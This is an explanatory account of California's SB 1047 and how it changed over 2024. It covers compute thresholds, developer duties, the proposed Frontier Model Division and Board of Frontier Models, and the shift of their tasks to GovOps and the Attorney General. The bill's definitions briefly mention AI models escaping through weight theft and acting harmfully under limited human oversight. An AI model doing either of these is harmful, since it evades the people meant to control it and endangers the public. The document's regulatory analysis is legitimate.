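# California's proposed Frontier Model Division and Board of Frontier Models

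## What SB 1047 set out to regulate, and how California creates a state office

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Early versions would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to oversee the companies that build such models. In June 2024 legislators put a Board of Frontier Models above the Division, and in August they removed the Division and kept the Board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither body came into being. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025 and gave its tasks to existing state offices.

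In the California legislature, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose or promote it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of industry associations against the bill.

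### Which models the bill covered

"Frontier model" is a loose term for the most capable current general-purpose AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 2 April, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. A statute needs a firmer definition, preferably one that a company can check before it starts work. Wiener based his on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from its data. A model became a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

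The committee printed Wiener's argument for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. He observed that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, even if performance on any one task is harder to foresee. By his estimate, the largest models of the day had used about 10^25 operations. Tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to begin mandatory testing at the next tenfold step. The figure also matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI. By Wiener's numbers, the bill would have covered no existing model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), pointed out that the European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

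The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year, and that size is a poor measure of danger because a small model in malicious hands can do more harm than a large one in responsible hands. Wiener first addressed obsolescence with a performance test. Under the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model below the compute threshold was still covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to match a 10^26-operation model of 2024 on common benchmarks. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. By June, a cost test had replaced the performance test.

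From then on, the bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost test changed little at first, because training at the 10^26 threshold would already cost more than $100 million, as the law firm Akin Gump had reported in February in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024). It would have mattered much more as computing got cheaper, because models of a given size could have fallen outside the bill regardless of what they could do. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations. If the price then fell by half, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The Assembly committee recognized this problem and noted that only the Legislature could change the dollar figure.

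Under the June text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained the finished model further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have made a new covered model and taken over responsibility for it. Below that amount, the original developer stayed responsible. The Assembly committee doubted that the original developer could vouch for a model after that much retraining by others. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It compared this with OpenAI's statement that behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 training samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million. Nobody in 2024 knew where to set the threshold. Partly because the drafters doubted their own figures, the committee's remedy was to let a state body revise both compute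 thresholds by regulation from 2027.

### Critical harm and the duties of developers

The bill addressed catastrophe and left aside everyday complaints about AI such as bias, fraud or bad advice. In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "critical harm" was one that a covered model, or a derivative of one, caused or materially enabled by any of these routes:

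- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- conduct by a model under limited human oversight that causes mass casualties or damage on the same scale, and that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

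The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Drafters had trouble wording this exception. Early versions covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, and the Assembly committee observed that this wording might not cover stabbings by an autonomous robot, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife.

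Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Each year, the developer had to hire an outside auditor and send the state a signed statement of compliance. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue over violations.

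Under the bill, developers did not need the state's permission to train or release a model. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". Companies were to judge the risk of their own models, while the state would receive documents, set some of the terms and go to court if things went wrong. Most of the argument over the Division and the Board was about who should receive the documents and set those terms.

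### The state bodies involved

Below the governor, California's executive branch has 11 cabinet-level agencies, each led by a secretary and made up mostly of departments. One of them is the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps). *Section 12803.2* of the California Government Code lists the bodies in GovOps, including the Department of Technology, the Department of General Services, the Department of Human Resources, the Franchise Tax Board and the two big public pension systems. Some of these, especially the tax bodies, deal with the public, but much of the agency's work is managing the state's own purchasing, buildings, hiring and computer systems.

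Wiener first placed the Division in the Department of Technology (CDT). The department approves and oversees state IT projects, and its director advises the governor on the state's information technology, sets technical standards for other departments and tries to cut duplicated spending. These duties all concern systems that public bodies buy or run, so inspecting the safety practices of private AI companies would have been a new kind of work for the department.

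Two other relevant offices, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) and the Attorney General, are outside GovOps. OES coordinates the state's preparation for and response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It had no operating role under SB 1047, but SB 53 later made it the recipient of incident reports. The Attorney General leads the state Department of Justice and represents the people of California in civil and criminal cases, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, a Sacramento research group. Voters elect the Attorney General, so the governor cannot dismiss the holder. The Attorney General usually acts through lawsuits, generally after someone has broken the law.

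A division is a unit of staff inside a larger body. Its head answers to a department director, who answers to an agency secretary, who answers to the governor, and a decision can pass through the whole chain without a vote. A board consists of appointed members who decide together. The statute that creates it can divide the appointments among the governor and the two houses of the Legislature, and can reserve seats for people with particular expertise. This makes a board harder for a single official to steer, but also slower to start, since several appointing powers have to find willing candidates before it has its full membership. These terms are used loosely. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the Board of Frontier Models "a new state agency", although it would have been a small body within GovOps.

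### What a new office needs

A regulator can direct private companies only as far as a statute allows. SB 1047 would have added a section to the Government Code to create the state office, and a chapter to the Business and Professions Code to set requirements for developers.

Under the April text, the Division could charge developers fees, but the proceeds would have gone into a special fund that it could spend only after the Legislature appropriated the money. The Division would therefore have depended on the state budget even if fees covered all its costs. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, but in the final text that section took effect only if a budget act funded it. Even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, CalCompute might not have been built.

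The state must then staff the office. The governor appoints the heads of most departments and many board members, and the state Senate must usually confirm these appointments, according to the news site California Globe. If a post is vacant, an office may have no one to exercise its legal powers.

To bind companies, a California state office must also make regulations under the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The office publishes its proposed text with its reasons, takes written comments for at least 45 days and answers them. It then sends the file to the Office of Administrative Law, which checks that regulations are clear, necessary and legally valid, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Our Departments, Boards and Programs*. A rule that skips this required procedure is an "underground regulation", which a company can challenge in court. The process commonly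 takes many months, and SB 1047 allowed for delay. If the new compute thresholds were not ready by 1 January 2027, the figures in the statute would have stayed in force.

### How a bill becomes law

The bill's provisions for the Division and the Board changed at particular stages of its passage, and different people can rewrite a bill at each stage.

A bill goes first to one or more policy committees in the house where it began. These committees consider its merits and often negotiate amendments with the author. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the Senate on 7 February 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 2 April. A bill that the Legislature's lawyers have marked as "fiscal" then generally moves on to the Appropriations Committee, as Capitol Weekly's *The suspense file process in the California Legislature* explains.

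Appropriations committees estimate what a bill would cost the state and put the costlier ones on a "suspense file". The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* puts the threshold at $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, depending on the fund that would pay. A bill that sets up an office with even a few staff will almost always exceed it. Twice a year, each committee goes quickly through hundreds of suspended bills and announces which may proceed, often with amendments, and which will not advance that year. Chairs do not usually explain their choices in public, and a bill can stall for reasons other than cost, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether cost or opposition stopped a new office. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's suspense file on 6 May by a vote of 7 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records, and came off it that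 month.

Most bills need a simple majority on the floor, which is 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill then started again in the Assembly, which has its own policy committees, Appropriations Committee, suspense file and floor vote. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, all after the Senate vote.

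When the second house changes a bill, the first house must vote to accept or reject all the changes together, a step called concurrence. If it rejects them, the two houses can send the bill to a conference committee of three senators and three Assembly members, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Concurrence votes are concentrated in the last days of the session, when there is little time for a conference. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate concurred the next day. The version the Senate had passed in May created a Frontier Model Division inside CDT, but the final version did not.

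The governor may sign a bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. California Globe estimates that at the end of a session the governor decides on about 1,000 bills over 30 days. The Legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote of each house, but almost never does. SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024.

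## February to July 2024: the Division, then a board above it

The bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 would have made the Frontier Model Division mainly an office that received and read documents from AI companies and issued guidance. It placed the division inside the California Department of Technology (CDT) and gave it twelve duties. The bill did not specify who would lead the division, how many people it would employ or what they would need to know about AI.

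### The Division inside the Department of Technology

Most of the Division's work would have started with filings from developers. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to enable one of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. A developer that could rule this out made a "positive safety determination", certified it under penalty of perjury and sent the Division its reasons. A developer that could not had to send the Division its safety and security protocol, and an updated copy within ten business days of any change. It also had to file a certification every year, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certification had to describe the model's dangerous capabilities and the results of testing, and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent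 harm even if the company followed it.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The clock started when they learned of the incident, or of facts that gave them reasonable grounds to believe one had happened. In February the list of incidents had four entries:

- a model behaving unsafely over a sustained period without a user asking it to;
- theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model;
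- a critical failure of the controls around a hazardous capability;
- unauthorized use of such a capability.

The California Legislature's July text narrowed this to events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The Division was to review the annual certifications and publish a summary of its findings. It was also to publish the incident reports without names, although so few companies could afford to train a covered model that readers might often have guessed who was involved. If the Division suspected from the filings that a company had broken the law, it could advise the Attorney General. It could also ask the operators of large computing clusters for their records on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The operators had to keep those records for seven years.

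The Division's guidance would have worked much like binding rules. Under the February text, a developer without a positive safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance" before it started training. That term included guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, as well as industry best practices and the work of standards organizations. The developer's safety protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division set in guidance, and the Attorney General could sue over a breach of these duties. The section creating the Division did not exempt it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could have challenged the guidance as an underground regulation.

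The Division could also affect a developer's legal position just by identifying a risk. A positive safety determination did not protect a developer if it overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, and any risk the Division had identified before the model's release counted as foreseeable.

The remaining duties were more advisory. The Division was to run confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaching antitrust law, help the Legislature with AI bills on request, and monitor AI risks and markets. It was to appoint a committee on open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. A separate committee would advise the governor on when an AI event might justify declaring a state of emergency, and the Division would issue guidance on which events were likely to qualify and what the governor could order in response. The Division also had to draft model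 jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom an AI model had injured, considering how the developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies and whether following it might have avoided the harm. It would have sent the drafts to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts.

To pay for this work, the Division had to charge fees, including one for each certification, that covered only its reasonable costs. It could not spend the money until the Legislature appropriated it, and the bill appropriated nothing.

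Certification fees depended on covered models, and by Wiener's estimate none existed yet, so the office would probably have needed general state money to hire its first staff and write its first guidance. Later, a handful of companies would have shared the whole cost. Hypothetically, if the office cost $5 million a year and had five developers to charge, each would have paid about $1 million a year.

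### No power to sue, inspect or license

Only the Attorney General could take a developer to court. The February text required the Attorney General to sue if they found reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, a duty that would have given the Division's advice some force. By July, the bill stated that the Attorney General "may" sue.

The Division could not fine anyone or order a shutdown. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A developer that spent $200 million on a model, excluding labour, would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The court could also order a company to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

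The Division also lacked investigators' powers. It could specify extra information for the annual certification, but its listed duties did not allow it to enter a company's premises, test a model or compel testimony. If a developer described its tests misleadingly, the Division would have had to learn of this from the paperwork, an incident report or someone inside the company. The bill protected employees who disclosed violations, but directed their disclosures to the Attorney General.

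The bill also required no licence, so the Division could not block a model by withholding one. A developer made the safety determination itself, without waiting for the Division to agree. If it made that determination only after training, it could submit its certification up to 30 days after the model went on the market. The bill prohibited training or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but if the state disagreed with a developer's judgement of that risk, it had to persuade a court.

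### Criticism in the spring

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the Division as the "central governmental entity" overseeing frontier AI in California. It suggested that Wiener strengthen both the Division and the Attorney General, perhaps by allowing or requiring audits by the government or accredited outside firms.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had made a similar case in its letter of support. The bill mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate", and the institute objected that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It suggested that Wiener either let the Division audit companies itself or require independent audits by firms the Division had certified. The committee agreed that such audits might be critical, given how technical the work would be,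 and added that the state should build up the Division's resources.

Industry groups mostly attacked the duties on developers, but one of their complaints directly concerned the Division. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody could "incorporate all covered guidance" when it was unclear what counted as an industry best practice or a standards organization. It wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body working on safety standards for advanced models, and to tie any requirements to the standards it produced. The coalition added that NIST and other federal agencies were already writing testing guidelines, so a separate state scheme would leave companies unsure which standards to follow.

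Wiener replied that he had left the definition of guidance open on purpose, because the field would keep changing and no one could yet list every guideline or the bodies that would write them. He doubted that the White House and Congress would act together and argued that California had to step in rather than wait for Washington. The Senate Judiciary Committee accepted part of the coalition's case, calling the language "arguably overly vague", and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

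The complaint about guidance was a good one. A company cannot easily prove that it has followed every safety practice that experts "generally recognize". A regulator could have solved the problem by publishing a definitive list, but under the bill the Division's guidance was only one source among several. A developer could have followed all of it and still faced a claim that it had missed a best practice from elsewhere. The argument for waiting was weaker because it depended on federal work eventually producing binding duties, which the coalition could not promise.

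Another opponent, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, questioned whether such an office would have anything to oversee. It said the dangers the bill was meant to address were imagined, with "no basis in reality". The committee answered that the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement showed that people other than the bill's sponsors shared the concern, but it was not evidence of how likely a catastrophe was.

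The bill advanced in the Senate despite these disputes. The Senate Appropriations Committee had held SB 313 of 2023, an earlier proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, on its suspense file. On 16 May 2024 the committee approved SB 1047 with amendments by 5 votes to 0, as LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records. The Division stayed in CDT through all five rounds of Senate amendments listed in the California Legislature's 5 June text.

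### June: thresholds and auditors

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made the larger changes. On 18 June it approved the bill 8 to 0 with a long set of amendments. The committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains the amendments and includes the proposed text.

By this time the bill had dropped three of the Division's original duties: hosting confidential meetings, helping the Legislature and monitoring the market. It had added a duty to issue guidance by July 2026 on whether a given model was covered. The committee replaced that guidance with a much stronger duty to issue regulations, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, setting the amount of computing power that made a model a covered model. The Division would set one threshold for newly trained models and another for fine-tuned ones.

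The committee wanted a way to raise or lower the thresholds. It thought the most powerful models of the day, trained with about 10^25 operations, were unlikely to be capable of critical harm, but that better data and designs might one day make a model of that size dangerous. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also prove harmless, in which case it would make little sense to test them all rigorously five years later, when models ten or a thousand times larger might exist. The committee also wanted to avoid "overwhelming the Frontier Model Division".

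The Division could not choose any number it liked. Its definition had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and it had to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. In writing the rule, the Division had to consider three things:

- how much computing power had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable such harm;
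- similar thresholds in federal law;
- the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community.

A company could have used these criteria to challenge a threshold in court, although they are broad enough to support quite different figures.

The Division could change only the computing threshold, not the $100 million cost test. The dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026, but any other change to it would require a new law.

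This made it hard for the Division to bring smaller models under the bill. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost $10 million, so it would still fall outside the bill if the Division lowered the threshold to that level. If 10^26 operations cost $200 million instead, the Division could have brought in models trained with as few as 5 × 10^25 operations, but no fewer. Each fall in the price of computing would have left less scope for lowering the threshold. Before long, only raising it would have affected newly trained models, by exempting some of them from the bill.

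The Division had much more freedom with fine-tuned models, because the June text set no minimum cost for the fine-tuning itself. The original model had to be a covered model, so it had already cost more than $100 million, but a company could have fine-tuned it for far less. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the starting threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million. If the Division had cut the threshold to 10^24, a company could have become the legally responsible developer of a covered model after spending about $1 million.

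The committee's reasoning supported a lower threshold, since it had noted that a small amount of retraining can change a model's behaviour. It also said that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train". That was accurate for the original model, but it could have misled a small company building on someone else's. A lower threshold would have shifted responsibility for heavily altered copies from the original developer to companies with fewer resources for safety testing. A higher threshold would have left more of that responsibility with the original developer. Choosing the threshold therefore meant deciding who was responsible for a modified model, as well as which models were dangerous enough to regulate.

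The existing thresholds would have stayed in force until the Division replaced them, so the state would still have had a definition even if the office was understaffed. The same provision would have given anyone content with the 10^26 threshold a reason to delay the new rule.

The Division's other new power concerned auditors. Since February the bill had required it to set up a process for accrediting outside auditors for three years at a time. Developers did not have to use them, and by June the bill called the process "optional". The committee made audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. This closely followed the Future of Life Institute's proposal for independent audits by firms certified by the Division.

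The same amendments took some authority away from the Division. It lost the power to require further information in the annual certification. Developers also no longer had to implement its guidance, only to "consider" it, along with guidance from NIST and other reputable standards organizations. This removed much of the uncertainty that the Chamber's coalition had complained about, but it left the Division with less influence over what companies did each day. The June text still described the guidance as including more specific "requirements" under the developers' duties, so a court would have had to work out what a requirement meant if companies only had to consider it.

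The committee also abolished the exemption that companies could claim by certifying their own models as safe, which the bill by then called a "limited duty exemption" instead of a "positive safety determination". Industry groups had complained that developers could not judge a model they had not yet trained, and the committee agreed that the exemption was confusing. It instead required every developer of a covered model to prepare a protocol and assess the risks. The Division would then have received a full set of documents on every covered model, including those that companies considered harmless.

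The committee's summary could easily have misled readers about who held these powers. It lists the fees, the jury instructions and the threshold regulations under the advisory committee for open-source AI, as if the advisory committee would carry them out. The proposed bill text in the same document gives all three to the Division, so the listing is almost certainly a formatting error. The advisory committee could only give advice and write guidelines for evaluating less dangerous models. Law firms' summaries contained similar errors. Foley's said the Division could make rules "for open-source AI", a power the bill text did not give it.

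### The five-member Board

Under the changes made by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Division would now decide which companies the law covered and, through its control over auditors, how strictly the law applied to them. The committee concluded that this called for transparency, accountability and public participation. It moved the Division out of CDT and placed it directly in GovOps, under the supervision of a new Board of Frontier Models. The Board would also be independent of CDT and would have members from 1 January 2026.

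| Seat | Appointed by | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the open-source community | Governor | Required |
| Member of the AI industry | Governor | Required |
| Member of academia | Governor | Required |
| Member with no specified background | Speaker of the Assembly | Not required |
| Member with no specified background | Senate Rules Committee | Not required |

The committee hoped that putting people with different perspectives in charge would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". The reserved seats gave a voice to two groups that feared the bill, the AI industry and open-source developers. No seat was reserved for an expert in AI safety, national security or emergency response, although the academic member or the Legislature's appointees could have had such a background.

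The governor could also appoint an executive officer, subject to Senate confirmation, to run the Board from day to day, and could dismiss the officer at any time. The committee's summary calls this person an executive director, but the bill text uses "executive officer".

These appointments would have given the governor more influence than the term "independent board" suggests. The governor would have chosen three of the five members and the head of administration. The Senate would have had to confirm all four, and its Rules Committee would have chosen one of the other two members, so a governor could not have filled the Board with allies whom the Senate opposed. Once in office, however, the governor's three appointees could have outvoted the Legislature's two on any decision.

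The text set no term length for Board members and no quorum, and it did not specify when the industry member should stay out of a decision affecting their own company. It assigned the threshold regulations, like almost every other task, to the Division under the Board's "direct supervision", and did not require the Board to vote on them. The Board might have debated and approved every rule, or left most of the work to the executive officer and staff. The committee knew that the design was unfinished, and Wiener agreed to keep developing the Board's structure and responsibilities.

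The timetable was also tight. If members took their seats on 1 January 2026, the Board and the Division would have had one year to find staff, draft two thresholds, take public comments and complete the state's review. They would then have had to start again almost at once, because the thresholds had to be updated annually. A late rule was tolerable because the bill kept the old figures in force, but the bill had no similar provision for the auditors.

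### Whether the certificate was a licence

The committee claimed that the bill created no licensing regime. That would have been true of the February text, but the committee's own amendments made it more doubtful.

A licence is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. Under the June text, a developer still needed no permission to train a model, and it needed none to release one until 2028. After that, it could not lawfully use or release a covered model without a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division, even if it had done all its safety work properly.

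The committee could have defended its description. A private firm would have issued the certificate, and the developer could have chosen any accredited firm and tried another if one refused. The Division would not have examined the model or approved its release. The auditor's task was to confirm that the developer had met its legal duties, and the text gave auditors no general discretion to decide whether the public should have the model.

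Those points show only that the state would not have issued the permission itself, not that permission was unnecessary. The proposed system for AI models had the same general structure as California's smog checks. Many car owners in the state must get a smog certificate from a private, state-licensed test station before they can renew their registration, and it would be odd to say that they need no official approval to drive.

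The text made no provision for delay, which made the resemblance closer. If the Division had accredited nobody by January 2028, because of a shortage of money, staff or suitable applicants, no developer could have obtained a certificate. Read strictly, the text would then have barred every developer from using or releasing a covered model, even if no official had found a particular model dangerous. A court or the Legislature might well have intervened, but companies could not have counted on it.

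The burden would have depended on whether a developer needed one certificate for the whole company or one for each model, which the text did not settle. It required auditors to certify that developers complied with their duties, which suggests one certificate per company. But it also required developers to get a certificate before using a covered model or a derivative of one, which could mean a new certificate for each model or even each modified version. A company-wide certificate would have resembled permission to operate in the industry, while separate certificates would have been closer to the approval of individual products and much slower for companies that release updates often.

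The committee was therefore right that the state would not license the training of models or approve releases itself, but its denial of licensing was too broad. From 2028, its version of the bill would have required developers to get permission from private auditors under state control before releasing a covered model.

The committee's amendments entered the bill on 20 June. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan, and the version amended the next day removed both the certificate and the Division's power to accredit auditors. The California Legislature's July text required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but they could release a model without waiting for the audit. The auditor had to follow the profession's best practices, and the Division could only publish guidance on what those were.

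The auditor had to write a report assessing what the developer had done to comply, identifying any violations and recommending improvements. The developer had to include the latest report in its annual certification to the Division. An unfavourable report would have given the Division better evidence to pass to the Attorney General than a company's account of its own conduct, but it would not have taken a model off the market. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and the Attorney General still had to go to court to enforce it. These changes made the committee's statement about licensing accurate.

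The bill would still impose "substantial compliance obligations" on those training the most powerful and well-funded models, according to a summary for clients that the law firm Orrick (2024) published on 19 July. But the Division could no longer decide who was fit to audit AI companies, which was one of the two powers that had led the committee to put a board above it. Developers still only had to consider its guidance. The Division kept the power to set the computing thresholds, and the Board kept its five seats.

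## August 2024: the Division removed and a nine-member board kept

By late July 2024, SB 1047 had only the Appropriations Committee, chaired by Oakland Democrat Buffy Wicks, left to clear before the Assembly floor. The committee put the bill on its suspense file in early August, according to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024). On 15 August, it passed the bill with amendments from Wiener that removed the Frontier Model Division, gave its rule-making tasks to GovOps and enlarged the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine.

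### What Anthropic asked for

One request to remove the Division came from Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models and a company that the bill would have regulated. In a letter to Wicks on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if the Legislature adopted all of its proposed changes, including deleting the section that created the Division.

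Anthropic mainly objected to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the state could sue a developer whose safety protocol fell below the required standard, even if nobody had been hurt. In Anthropic's view, the bill needed a new agency only because someone had to define that standard, and the company doubted that anyone yet knew enough to do so. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and when they first applied it to a product launch they found many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state office with a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things. It added that many people reasonably feared the Division might harm startups and independent developers, depending on its "opinions or political agenda".

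Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own safety protocols, which would have left the Division with no standards to write. The state would step in before any harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

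The letter made three specific requests about the Division's work:

- delete the Division;
- let GovOps raise the threshold for covered models, after public notice and comment;
- have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with the Division.

The word "raise" meant that GovOps could have exempted more models as evidence of their safety built up, but could not have brought smaller ones under the law. It would also have had no role in guidance or auditing.

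Anthropic was right that the field had few settled practices for a regulator to adopt, but it overstated the Division's power to impose bad ones. By July, developers only had to consider the Division's guidance, and only the Attorney General could sue them. A judge might still have treated a company's departure from the guidance as evidence of carelessness.

### Where each duty went

Wicks announced the committee's decisions on 315 bills in a single hearing. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), she said the SB 1047 amendments would "change reporting and auditing requirements" and narrow the plan for CalCompute, but she did not mention the Division.

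The Frontier Model Division appears nowhere in the enrolled text, the final version of the bill that the California Legislature sent to the governor. Some online bill trackers wrongly describe that version as creating the Division.

| Task | July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Division sets them by regulation | GovOps sets them by regulation |
| Safety guidance | Division issues it | GovOps issues it |
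| Standards for auditors | Division issues non-binding guidance | GovOps issues binding regulations |
| Annual compliance statements | Developers send them to the Division | Developers send them to the Attorney General |
| Safety incident reports | Developers send them to the Division | Developers send them to the Attorney General |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Developers send them to the Division | Developers publish redacted copies and also send these to the Attorney General |

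Nathan Calvin gave the official reason for the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. He wrote that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", so Wiener had moved the Division's three most important responsibilities to an existing agency. The change removed no enforcement powers, since the Division had never been able to sue or fine anyone.

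#### GovOps

GovOps had to complete all three tasks by 1 January 2027 and repeat them every year. In setting the thresholds, it had to consider much the same evidence as the Division would have, and it could raise or lower them.

Wiener did limit GovOps's power over fine-tuned models. Under the June text, the Division could have set the fine-tuning threshold so low that a small company became legally responsible for someone else's model. The enrolled text added a minimum cost of $10 million, adjusted for inflation, which no agency could change. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so a threshold below that would have covered no additional models. Anthropic had suggested setting the minimum at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $200 million, that would have protected anyone who spent less than $20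 million on fine-tuning.

The new cost test also left an apparent gap. The original developer stayed responsible for "derivatives" of its model, but the enrolled definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a court might have read the definition more broadly.

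GovOps received more power over auditing than the Division had held in July. Its regulations would bind auditors and had to protect the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated them could face civil penalties. The regulations and the safety guidance had to be at least consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST. This partly met the Chamber coalition's spring request that California tie its requirements to federal work.

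The enrolled text required annual audits from 1 January 2026, two years earlier than the July text, but gave GovOps until 2027 to write the rules for them. For the first year, auditors would have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

#### The Attorney General

Under the amended bill, developers would have sent nearly all their required filings to the Attorney General. A company would have had to submit its first statement of compliance within 30 days of putting a covered model to use, and a new one each year. A senior officer would still have had to sign each statement, but no longer under penalty of perjury. Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports did not change. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to show the Attorney General their customer records on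 request.

The enrolled text would have let developers redact their published protocols and audit reports only as far as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have asked for the full versions. Academics, journalists and rival companies could have read the redacted documents themselves, whereas under the July text a state office would have received the complete documents automatically and outsiders would have depended largely on its summaries.

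The amendments also narrowed what the Attorney General could win in court. The large penalties, which depended on a model's training cost, now applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer simply failed to publish its protocol, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order it to comply, but could not seek one of these penalties.

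### Duties that nobody inherited

Several of the Division's tasks disappeared from the bill:

- reviewing developers' annual filings and publishing a summary of the findings;
- publishing incident reports without company names;
- advising the Attorney General on possible violations;
- advising on when an AI event might justify a state of emergency;
- appointing an advisory committee on open-source models;
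- drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits over AI injuries;
- charging developers fees to pay for the work.

The largest gap came from losing the annual reviews and the advice to the Attorney General. The enrolled text required developers to send their statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, but it did not require the office to review them and provided no technical staff to do so. The Attorney General could have hired AI specialists or consulted outside experts. But because other cases also needed lawyers and money, the office could have filed the documents away until a disaster or a whistleblower drew attention to them.

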